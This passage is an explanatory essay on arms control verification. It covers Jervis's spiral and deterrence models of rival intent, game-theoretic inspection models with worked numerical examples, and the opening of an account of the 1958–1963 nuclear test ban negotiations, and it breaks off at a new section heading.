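# Spiral and deterrence models of rival intent and the verification standards each implies

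## Two pictures of a rival, and what verification has to do under each

An arms control agreement limits, reduces or bans weapons. No world government polices it, so each party has to judge whether the other is keeping its word. Before signing, a state has to decide how good its chances of catching a violation must be. Afterwards, it has to interpret evidence that is nearly always incomplete. Both judgments depend partly on what satellites, sensors and inspectors can detect, but also a good deal on what the state believes its rival wants.

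Two beliefs about a rival's intent recur in the literature on war and arms control. A state may think that its rival is frightened and arms for protection, or that the rival is watching for weakness and will exploit it. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed both views in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and scholars now call the first the spiral model and the second the deterrence model.

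### The security dilemma

The spiral model builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas British naval superiority posed no such risk to Germany. Jervis finds this half right. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the Germans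 also knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Fear can then produce a result that nobody wants. Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one of them runs off after a rabbit the rest get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the others had better chase a rabbit too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, turn this into a small mathematical model of two states. Each state is either "normal" or "bad", and a bad state always arms. A normal state receives 1 if both hold back and 0 if both arm. It receives *g*, which is less than 1, if it arms while the other holds back, and it loses *l* if it holds back while the other arms. Let μ stand for its prior belief: the probability that it gives, before any new evidence arrives, to the rival being the bad kind. Suppose also that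 a normal rival would hold back. Holding back is then worth (1 − μ) − μ*l* on average, and arming is worth (1 − μ)*g*, so a normal state does at least as well by holding back only if

μ ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

In an example with invented numbers, *g* is 0.5. If the loss *l* is 1, a normal state can tolerate a one-in-three chance that its rival is bad. If *l* is 4, the tolerable chance falls to one in nine. Two states that would both prefer peace will arm against each other once their mistrust passes this limit.

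How much a state would lose by being cheated matters here as much as how far it mistrusts its rival, and Jervis makes this point with a historical example. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown itself because it was an island with stable politics, but Austria could not, because it had strong powers on its borders. A state that can withstand being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Two governments may therefore demand quite different standards of verification from the same rival even when they hold the same opinion of it.

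### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Under the spiral model, conflict grows because states that want security misread each other's defensive measures as aggression. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, describes the sequence. One state threatens or punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The other, angry or frightened, becomes more hostile. The first concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. The standard example is the outbreak of war in 1914. In Grey's later account, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, each side saw the other's arms purchases as hostile acts, and an arms race and a web of alliances followed.

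The misreading is easy to make because leaders tend to think their own intentions, especially peaceful ones, are obvious, as Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception*. A government that assumes its rival knows it is harmless will see the rival's arming as proof of bad intent.

Some spirals involve no such mistake. *Three Types of Spirals*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, describes states that know they are threatening others and see no other way to be safe. He reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception. The distinction matters for verification because accurate information can correct a misperception but cannot remove a real threat. An exact count of one side's missiles will not reassure the other side if those missiles could destroy its forces in a surprise attack.

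In the deterrence model, by contrast, conflict comes from aggressors who take concessions or weak enforcement as an invitation to go further. The defender wrongly expects a concession to satisfy the aggressor, who then expects the defender to give way again. The aggressor may therefore dismiss a serious warning and blunder into war. The remedy is firmness and credible threats. The standard example is the 1930s, when British leaders, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler's Germany as a state with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks this policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but it was disastrous with the Germany they faced.

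Jervis (1988) concedes in *War and Misperception* that neither example fits its model very well. He thinks nobody could have stopped Hitler without a war, and that if Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought sooner and on better terms. In 1914, the powers may have judged one another's intentions more or less correctly. A visible spiral also does not prove that the spiral model applies. American and Japanese hostility rose step by step through the 1930s, up to the oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks the steps mostly revealed a conflict over China that was real from the start.

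He therefore treats the dispute between the two camps as largely a dispute about what a particular state wants. The same adviser can consistently recommend conciliation toward one rival and firmness toward another. The hard part is telling the two kinds of rival apart, and intentions may stay unclear even after the archives open.

Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Crises and new weapons attract attention, while restraint tends to pass unnoticed. He bases this judgement on selected cases, and admits that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations. Formal modellers are divided too. Andrew Kydd, who built an early mathematical version of the spiral model, concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers probably make up a small share of the conflicts we observe. Security seekers are states that would keep an agreement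 if they were confident that the other side would keep it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that Kydd's conclusion need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. If neither state can tell how the other perceived its past actions, avoidable conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misperceiving any single act approaches zero.

### Greedy, insecure, or both

The spiral and deterrence models each describe a rival with one dominant motive. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separates two motives: greed, meaning a desire to expand for reasons other than security, and insecurity. Each is a matter of degree, and a state's level of one does not determine its level of the other. The spiral model assumes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, while the deterrence model assumes one that is very greedy but secure. This second rival understands that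 the defender has no aggressive aims against it, and it interprets concessions as weakness. Neither model includes a state that is both greedy and insecure, which Glaser considers the most important omission.

It is hard to choose between the models when a state is both greedy and fearful. A threat that restrains its greed may also deepen its fear and give it a new reason to arm, while a concession that calms its fear may encourage its greed. The two motives can even share a source. A state may justify expansion by claiming to be insecure and come to believe it, or it may fail to notice that its own aggression provoked the alliances around it. Similarly, evidence that Germany wanted war in 1914 does not by itself refute the spiral model. Glaser points out that one would also have to show that insecurity did not drive that wish.

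Under an arms agreement, a greedy state will often behave as an opportunist, meaning it would break the agreement whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, even if the other side complies. If it is also insecure, it may cheat out of fear when the gain alone would not tempt it. Verification then has to both deter it from cheating and reassure it. Glaser observes that governments unsure which model applies can arrive at the same policies as governments that firmly believe the rival has mixed motives.

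### Monitoring and verification

Verification is how one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Woolf (2011), in the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides it into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Monitoring is only the collection of data. Much of the data comes from national technical means, which are the satellites, seismic stations and other sensors that a state runs without entering the rival's territory. States would run these even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary intelligence. In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors work inside a state's territory or facilities, which normally requires that state's consent in a treaty.

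Analysts then sort the data and compare sources, and political leaders evaluate the result. Woolf regards this evaluation as essentially political. It may be unclear whether the treaty allows an activity, some gaps in the data will remain, and the leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous finding matters enough to act on. If they conclude that something is wrong, the next step is resolution, in which they can ask for an explanation, press for a correction or respond in some other way.

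The detection probability is the chance that verification finds a given violation within a given time, if it occurs. A figure of 90 per cent means little without the violation and the period it refers to, since a single hidden missile is much harder to find than a hundred. The usual concern is a militarily significant violation, which is one large enough to change the military balance if it is not answered in time. A false alarm is a finding of a violation when there is none. With a given set of instruments, detection and false alarms tend to rise together, because analysts who report every unexplained truck at a missile base will miss few violations but will often accuse the other side wrongly.

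### Why a refused inspection fits both pictures

An opportunist would refuse to let inspectors into a military base that held something forbidden. A security seeker might also refuse, because the inspectors would learn where its forces are weak or where to aim. A similar concern arose in the American debate over New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010. Some people doubted that the treaty's monitoring provisions would reveal enough about Russia. Others, Woolf reports, worried that Russia would learn too much about American forces.

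A government that already believes one picture can take the refusal as confirmation. Something similar happened in 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO, the Western military alliance, was aimed only at armed aggression. He said a nation that claimed otherwise should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis quotes the exchange to show how a government that takes its own harmlessness for granted treats an objection as proof of guilt.

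Consent to inspection is also ambiguous, because a state may agree to it either because it has nothing to hide or because it trusts its hiding places. Leaders can see a threat even in acts that a disinterested observer would consider partly cooperative. Jervis cites how John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, viewed the Soviet arms cuts of the mid-1950s. A proven violation doesn't establish motive either, since a security-seeking state may cheat first if it expects the other side to cheat.

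Some of this dependence on prior belief is rational. In another version of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky let one state act first while the other sees only an imperfect signal of what it did. A hostile act always looks hostile. A peaceful act also looks hostile with probability π, which amounts to a false alarm rate. If normal states act peacefully and bad ones do not, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the chance that the rival is bad after a hostile-looking signal:

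μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π).

With a hypothetical false alarm rate of 10 per cent, an observer who started with a 5 per cent suspicion ends at about 34 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent ends at about 91 per cent after seeing the same signal. Neither has reasoned badly. People also hold on to an image of a rival for longer than the evidence warrants, and Jervis cites the finding from cognitive psychology that images change slowly in the face of contrary information. Outside observers find it hard to distinguish such stubbornness from a strong prior belief.

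### What a belief about intent changes

A state's belief about its rival can alter an arms agreement in three ways. First, it affects how much detection the state needs to deter cheating. An opportunist weighs the gain from a violation against the penalty and the chance of getting caught, so a state that expects to face one has reason to set a high required detection probability, the lowest at which it will accept an agreement. (Inspection games, a branch of game theory, supply formulas for this probability.) Second, the belief affects how the state interprets evidence, as with the refused inspection. Third, it affects what the state wants verification for.

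Under the deterrence model, verification is meant to catch cheats, or at least to make them expect to be caught. According to Woolf, treaty provisions can make cheating more complicated and expensive, or help detect it earlier. A government with this purpose wants to see as much of its rival as possible and will regard access to its own bases mainly as a concession. Under the spiral model, verification is mainly meant to reassure the fearful, including the rival, so the rival needs to inspect too.

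Verification matters under the spiral model too, because a security seeker keeps an agreement only if it is confident that the other side does. People who conclude that a merely frightened rival needs no watching, and that verification can therefore be lax, overlook this. Jervis argues that inspection can ease the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection calms immediate worries and gives warning of future dangers, although even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the rival will not become aggressive later. Jervis also recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before it risks more. Glaser likewise expects that limits with adequate verification can make both sides more confident that no build-up is coming, and can correct mistaken beliefs about motives.

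The spiral model can call for more inspection than the deterrence model does, with each side inspecting the other. It can also call for more care about false alarms, since a wrong accusation feeds the fears that the agreement was supposed to calm. It allows some leniency over small breaches that the state could survive. The deterrence model does not always lead to more inspection, because a government that is sure it faces a determined opportunist may decide that no inspection would be good enough and refuse to sign.

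An arms buildup can worsen the security dilemma by giving a rival that armed from fear more reason to be afraid. Richard Perle, later an Assistant Secretary of Defense, did not account for this when he argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that the weapons would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and merely a waste of money if it was peaceful. Jervis prefers policies that would not fail disastrously if the belief behind them proved wrong, with enough firmness to discourage an aggressor and enough reassurance to avoid provoking a frightened state. In 1988 he thought that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to combine firmness and reassurance.

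## Inspection games: how a belief about the rival sets the required detection probability

### Research for the disarmament agency

The United States set up its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, during long negotiations with the Soviet Union over a ban on nuclear tests. The agency later paid for mathematical research on inspection and on how two suspicious governments might disarm step by step. The researchers used game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

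In an inspection game, an inspectee has promised to obey a rule but may have an interest in breaking it, and an inspector looks for a way of checking that will make the inspectee obey. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues recount in *Inspection games in arms control* (1996) that research from 1961 to 1968 concentrated on a test ban. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the research shifted to accounting for nuclear material, where measurement errors matter, and from about 1985 to the treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

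The early models dealt with how to ration inspections. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation wrote about an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. The mathematician Harold Kuhn took up the problem in a 1963 report to the agency. Dresher had assumed that whatever one side loses, the other wins. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption. An inspector who catches a cheat has still lost the agreement, and both sides may prefer compliance.

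From 1965 to 1968 Michael Maschler also worked with Robert Aumann and Richard Stearns on what the agency called the gradual disarmament problem. Aumann (1995), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that neither side could tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because it did not know the other side's arsenal or production capacity. Each would have to learn from the other's actions over repeated rounds. The results went into three reports to the agency that hardly anyone could obtain. Sorin recalls in *Reviews and Comments* that he found their code numbers in 1978 and got copies only through a chance meeting with a colleague.

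### The deterrence threshold

Take a state that has signed an agreement and is thinking about breaking it. Let *g* be its gain if it cheats undetected, *c* its loss if the other side catches it, and *p* the detection probability. Compliance counts as zero. Cheating is then worth, on average,

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*.

The state does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, which means

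*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *c*).

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the payoff from compliance is zero. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The threshold depends heavily on the rival's payoffs. In a hypothetical case, a security seeker would gain 1 from a hidden violation, as a kind of insurance, and lose 9 if caught, because it values the agreement and fears what would follow its collapse. Its threshold is 0.10. An opportunist that would gain 6 and lose 4 has a threshold of 0.60. Inspectors who would catch one violation in three would therefore deter the security seeker, but the opportunist would still gain on average from cheating.

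The *p* in the formula is the chance of finding a violation that the rival has tried to hide. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspectee can manipulate the data, whereas ordinary statisticians can assume that nature is not trying to deceive them. The inspector therefore has to calculate *p* for the best concealment the rival can manage. Trials on unconcealed violations will give too high a figure.

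Part of the loss *c* comes from the future. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a cheat would forfeit later ones. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives the standard example. Two players each earn 2 per round while both cooperate and 1 while neither does, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 3. If a round lasts a year and detection ends cooperation for good, a state that values each year at 90 per cent of the one before risks losing 9 in future to gain 1 today. It therefore complies if the probability of detection is at least 1/9, or about 0.11. A state that values each year at 60 per cent of the one before risks losing 1.5, so its threshold is about 0.67.

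These two states want the same things each year and differ only in patience. The second is less patient, perhaps because its leaders do not expect to stay in office, and it needs about as much watching as the greedy opportunist above. A government that sees a rival tempted to cheat may therefore mistake a short time horizon for greed.

### When the state does not know which rival it faces

A state rarely knows whether its rival is a security seeker or an opportunist. Let *q* be the state's prior probability that the rival is an opportunist. The state can ask for a light regime with a detection probability of 0.10, which deters a security seeker from cheating, or a strict one with a detection probability of 0.60, which deters both types.

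Under the light regime an opportunist cheats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a violation does harm of 100 if inspectors miss it and 20 if they catch it. They miss it nine times in ten, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The strict regime prevents this harm but costs 23 more, in money, secrets exposed to foreign inspectors and concessions made to obtain it. It pays when

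92*q* > 23, or *q* > 23/92 = 0.25.

A state that sees a 24 per cent chance that its rival is an opportunist requires a detection probability of 0.10, while a state that puts the chance at 26 per cent requires 0.60. Two advisers who agree about the satellites, the costs and the harm, but differ by a couple of percentage points about the rival, could therefore recommend treaties that seem to come from opposite schools of thought.

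A detection probability of 0.35, halfway between 0.10 and 0.60, still leaves the opportunist with a profit, so it cheats anyway. The state pays for more inspection and gets a better chance of catching the violation, but doesn't prevent it. If cost rises in proportion to detection, each extra 0.10 of detection costs 4.6 and reduces harm by 8*q*. That is worth paying only when *q* is above about 0.58, and the state should switch to the strict regime at a much lower *q*. Negotiators who compromise on the midpoint may therefore end up with a treaty that is worse for the worried side than either 0.10 or 0.60.

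The turning point also depends on the damage a violation could do. If a missed violation did harm of 400 instead of 100, the expected harm under the light regime would be 362, and the strict regime would be the better choice once *q* passed about 6 per cent. In Jervis's account, Britain and Austria differed in this way after 1815, with the more exposed state demanding more even though it did not think worse of its neighbour.

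All of this assumes that the rival will accept the strict regime. If it refuses, the state must choose between the light regime and no agreement. Suppose that its expected loss without an agreement is 46. It should then accept the light regime if 92*q* is below 46, which means that *q*, the probability that the rival is an opportunist, is below 50 per cent. If *q* is between 25 and 50 per cent, the state should therefore argue for strict inspection but sign without it if the rival refuses. Its public demand then overstates its required detection probability, which gives the rival a reason to hold out.

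### Deterring a cheat and calming a worried state

The detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on how the inspected state sees its own gains and losses. The probability needed for assurance depends on what would make the inspecting state feel confident, after an inspection, that nobody is cheating. These two probabilities can be very different.

Let *q* now stand for the prior belief that the rival is cheating, and suppose that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would find a violation with probability *p* and find nothing, the remaining suspicion is

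*q*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *p*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose a government wants one clean inspection to reduce its suspicion that a rival is cheating to 5 per cent. It needs a detection probability of about 0.53 if its initial suspicion is 10 per cent, and about 0.965 if it is 60 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to inspecting a missile base or a sample of chips in a data centre.

A detection probability of 0.60 was enough to deter the opportunist in the earlier example. But if a government starts with a suspicion of 60 per cent, a clean result from that regime lowers it only to about 38 per cent. Its officials might well say that verification had failed, although the rival may be complying because the regime works.

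However, this government's initial suspicion of 60 per cent makes sense only if it doubts its own estimates of *g* and *c*. If it believed them, it would expect even an opportunist to comply under a detection probability of 0.60. It may instead think that the rival does not fear the penalty, or that the forbidden weapons were already hidden when the agreement began. Such a government has to get almost all its assurance from what the inspectors find.

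Repeating inspections can improve detection. Four independent inspections, each with a detection probability of 0.60, would together miss a violation only 2.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the single inspection at 0.965. But the inspections are not independent if inspectors visit the same declared sites each time, and if the violation is somewhere else, the fourth clean report adds nothing to the first. A mistrustful government is likely to suspect this, so it will tend to ask for access to undeclared sites where a more trusting one would accept another routine visit.

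Inspections that deter cheating also provide less information about which kind of rival a state faces. Above a detection probability of 0.60, the security seeker and the opportunist both comply, so inspections of either produce clean reports. A state can become confident that its rival is complying without learning anything about what the rival would do if inspections ended.

### Alarms that may be false

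The earlier calculation with Bayes's rule assumed that a hostile act always looks hostile, but real inspectors also miss violations. Suppose they detect a violation 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. An alarm should then multiply a government's estimate of the odds that its rival is cheating by nine, raising a suspicion of 5 per cent to 32 per cent and one of 60 per cent to 93 per cent. The first government has good grounds to ask for an explanation but would be wrong to announce a violation. The second will probably regard the matter as settled, and may read the first government's caution as weakness. A second, independent alarm would raise the first government's suspicion to about 81 per cent.

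The two governments' estimates also differ if the same inspectors report nothing. The estimate that started at 5 per cent falls to well under 1 per cent, and the one that started at 60 per cent falls to about 14 per cent. The second government would need another clean inspection to get below 5 per cent.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, which is less obvious. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada include a loss to the inspectee from a wrongful accusation. Call that loss *f* and the false alarm probability α. Compliance is then worth −α*f* instead of zero, and their condition for compliance, rewritten in the symbols used here, becomes

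*p* ≥ (*g* + α*f*) / (*g* + *c*).

A state that expects to be accused even if it complies has less to lose by violating. Suppose α is 0.10 and a false accusation lowers the security seeker's payoff by 5 and the opportunist's by 2. The required detection probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.15 for the security seeker and from 0.60 to 0.62 for the opportunist. The proportional increase is much larger for the security seeker, the state that wanted the agreement.

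There is a limit to how far an inspector should go in chasing every anomaly. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector chooses the alarm level at which the inspectee is just willing to comply. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996), starts from the observation that inspectees comply in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. On that view, most alarms may be false even with quite good instruments, because violations are rare. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Marc Kilgour also studied inspections that can err.

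Avenhaus and Okada show that if it makes no difference when inspectors discover a violation, only the overall chances of a missed violation and a false alarm matter. Under their assumptions, if the inspector wants early detection and the cheat wants delay, the useful measures are the average time until an alarm when a state is complying, which should be long, and when it is violating, which should be short. The second case is closer to what governments worry about, since a militarily significant violation matters most if they learn of it too late to respond.

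### Announcing the inspection plan

So far the detection probability has been fixed and known to the inspectee. In practice the inspector decides how often to inspect, and the inspectee has to guess. This uncertainty makes cheating more likely.

Suppose that each inspection costs the inspector 16 and always finds any violation. As before, the harm is 100 from a missed violation and 20 from a caught one. The inspectee is the opportunist with *g* = 6 and *c* = 4. If the inspector felt sure that the opportunist would comply, it would not inspect, to save money. The opportunist knows this and would cheat. If the inspector then inspected every time, the opportunist would comply, and the inspector would again be tempted not to inspect. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, with the inspector inspecting 60 per cent of the time and the opportunist cheating 20 per cent of the time. The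 inspector's average cost is 20.

Maschler proposed that the inspector announce its plan first. It commits to inspecting with a probability of 0.60, or slightly more, and uses a random device that the other side can check to decide each time. The opportunist can then do no better than comply. With no violations, the inspector's only cost is that of its inspections, which averages 0.60 × 16 = 9.6. This is half its previous cost, though it inspects just as often. Later writers call this inspector leadership.

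The inspectee cannot do the same because, as Maschler points out, it has promised to obey and can hardly threaten openly to break its word. The inspector must be able to bind itself, because it has to keep paying for inspections that it expects to find nothing. A legislature that cut inspections to save money after ten years of clean reports would undo the arrangement that produced them. Fixing the inspection rate in the treaty makes such cuts harder.

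A fixed quota of inspections creates a further problem, which Dresher's model illustrates. Suppose an agreement lasts two periods and allows one inspection, and the inspectee can gain 1 from a single violation or lose 1 if caught. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector uses its inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspectee complies as long as an inspection remains, but if the inspector has used it up, the inspectee cheats in the second period without risk. A violation therefore occurs one time in three. With more periods and inspections, the inspectee still complies only until the quota runs out. Because an unused inspection deters violations, using one on a doubtful signal gives up some deterrence in addition to the cost of the trip. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public random draw, so that the inspectee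 never knows the last inspection has passed.

The inspector may not know the inspectee's type when it makes its announcement. Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir studied inspector leadership under this kind of uncertainty in 1991. With the two types used here, the earlier calculation implies that the inspector has to announce 0.10 if *q* is below 0.25 and 0.60 if *q* is above it. If the inspector announces 0.10, an opportunist knows exactly what it risks, and cheating is worth 5 to it on average. Von Stengel credits the 1991 work with an argument for why an inspectee that is indifferent between complying and cheating should comply, which is that the inspector could otherwise make compliance the better choice by raising the inspection rate very slightly.

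### Why an opportunist may behave well for years

Waiting to see what the rival does might not remove the need to choose between 0.10 and 0.60. Jervis recommends small bargains as a way to observe the rival, and Schelling similarly suggested dividing a large agreement into consecutive parts, so that cheating on one part forfeits the rest. But the work of Aumann, Maschler and Stearns shows why good behaviour in the early parts may reveal very little.

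*Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1982) illustrates the dilemma of a player with private knowledge using the stock market. Someone learns that a small company has made a valuable discovery. If he buys many shares, everyone will notice and the price will jump, but if he buys few, he earns little. He does best with an order large enough to be worth placing but too small to attract attention. An opportunist under an arms agreement faces much the same dilemma, because every violation benefits it but may reveal its type.

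Suppose the opportunist expects a full agreement with a detection probability of 0.10, under which cheating will be worth 5. A small trial agreement comes first, with stakes a tenth as large, so that undetected cheating gains 0.6 and getting caught loses 0.4. The detection probability in the trial is 0.30, and if inspectors catch a violation there will be no full agreement. Cheating in the trial is worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30, but it also carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the later opportunity, an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The opportunist therefore complies, and so does the security seeker. Because both types comply, the trial's perfect record should leave the other side's belief unchanged.

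Aumann and Maschler found a general rule for pure conflict. Let *q* be the observer's belief about the informed player's type, and let *u*(*q*) be what the informed player can secure if it ignores what it knows. In a very long game, as Sorin explains, it can secure the value at *q* of the smallest concave function that never falls below *u*. If *u* is already concave, the informed player should conceal everything. If it is not, the player may gain by revealing a little information, choosing its moves at random with odds that depend on its type. The observer's belief then rises or falls, but if the observer is rational, the average of the possible new beliefs must equal the old one. For example, a belief of 0.30 can fall to 0.10 or rise to 0.60, but only if it falls 60 per cent of the time.

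Rivals in arms control have some common interests as well as conflicting ones, which makes honest signals possible. A security seeker can send a costly signal, an act that an opportunist would lose too much by imitating. Even so, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found situations in which incomplete information, lack of trust and the chance of cheating prevent cooperation that would benefit both sides.

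Small steps are still useful, because an opportunist complies while it is hiding its type, and the other side benefits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that in a long but finite series of dealings where each side is tempted to cheat, a small doubt about the other's motives is enough to keep both cooperating most of the time, until conflict breaks out in the last few rounds. A state that uses small steps should therefore worry about the final one, and should not save the largest stakes for it just because the rival has complied so far.

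### How far to trust the numbers

The thresholds are less precise than they look because nobody observes *g* and *c*. A government has to guess what a rival would gain from a hidden weapon and how much it would mind exposure, and it will base the guess largely on what it already thinks of the rival. Someone who holds the deterrence model will assume a large gain and a small loss, and so will calculate a high required detection probability. The calculation is still worth doing because it requires the adviser to state which assumption produces the demand, but it cannot show whether that assumption is right.

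The consequences of misjudging the opportunist's loss when caught depend on the direction of the error. If it would lose only 1, its threshold is 0.86, and a regime with detection of 0.60 does not deter it. If it would lose 9, the threshold is 0.40, and the state has paid for more inspection than it needed. A cautious government will add a margin, and a frightened one will add a large one. The sudden jump in demand at *q* = 0.25 also arises partly because the model has only two types. Glaser's mixed rivals, greedy and insecure in varying degrees, would have thresholds all along the scale, and a state that allowed for them would probably raise its demands more gradually.

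Penalties are a more serious difficulty. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later directed the disarmament agency, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. His article *After Detection – What?* (1961) brought the argument to a wider audience. Iklé complained that the debate on disarmament dwelt on how to detect violations, when "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) still called his question the fundamental one about compliance.

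The threshold formula shows how much is at stake. Suppose the injured state responds to a detected violation only with probability *r*, and that otherwise the cheat keeps its gain. The condition for compliance becomes

*pr* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *c*).

If the chance of a response to a detected violation is 80 per cent, the detection probability required to deter the opportunist rises from 0.60 to 0.75. At 60 per cent it reaches 1, and below that even certain detection cannot deter it. For the security seeker, a detection probability of 0.20 is enough even when the chance of a response is only 50 per cent. A government that fears an opportunist therefore needs to decide how it would respond to a positive finding, as well as secure inspection rights.

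Iklé's distinction between restoring the old situation and going beyond it also matters for the two types. If the injured state merely leaves the agreement and rearms, the violator loses whatever the agreement was worth to it, which may be a great deal for a security seeker. An opportunist that signed mainly to cheat loses almost nothing, so *c* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. Deterring an opportunist takes a penalty that goes beyond restoration, and such penalties are the hardest to carry out because they may harm or endanger the state that imposes them.

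Fear can change *g*, the gain from cheating. So far the security seeker's gain has been fixed at 1, but a frightened state's gain depends on what it thinks the other side is doing. The Academy's survey gives a version of Schelling's game of mutual distrust, which resembles Rousseau's stag hunt. Two countries each receive 4 if both choose peace and 2 if both choose war. If only one prepares for war, it receives 3 and the other 0. Schelling thought that sensible players who were sure of each other would choose peace, though not all game theorists agree.

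If a country assigns probability *s* to the other side secretly preparing for war, peace is worth 4(1 − *s*) to it and war is worth 2*s* + 3(1 − *s*). The gain from secretly preparing is the difference, 3*s* − 1. When *s* is below one third, the country gains nothing by preparing and would comply without inspection. Suppose that getting caught leaves it 2 worse off than complying would. With the country's aims unchanged, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 0.20 at *s* = 0.5 to about 0.41 at *s* = 0.8.

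A state facing such a rival can lower the detection probability it needs by letting the rival inspect the state's forces. If an inspection of the state's bases lowered *s* from 0.8 to 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.41 to zero, which no increase in the state's own inspections could achieve. With a secure, greedy rival, the same openness would not change the threshold and might help the rival cheat.

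## Three inspections or seven: the nuclear test ban talks of 1958–1963

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, which would end nuclear test explosions everywhere, including underground. By early 1963 the best-known disagreement was over how often foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to investigate suspicious tremors. Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out, no seismologist had produced either one.

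### Control before disarmament, or after

The two governments had disagreed about inspection since 1946. On 14 June that year, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would hand over control in stages as the authority's system of checks began to work. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal to ban atomic weapons by convention first and establish methods of enforcement afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the Americans saw a promise to disarm without assured control as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw inspection of military activities without disarmament as espionage.

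The Soviet view had changed little by the late 1950s, when Ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin complained that the test ban negotiators were arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. He meant that they were debating controls before they had agreed to a ban. An American might have answered that there was no point in agreeing to a ban without a way to verify compliance.

The fear of espionage had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could survey the other's territory. According to SIPRI, American leaders did fear a surprise attack and wanted the reassurance. But the United States also had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces, and the main thing it lacked was accurate information on where to aim. Flights over the Soviet Union would have supplied that information, so the Soviet refusal revealed little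 about Soviet intentions.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

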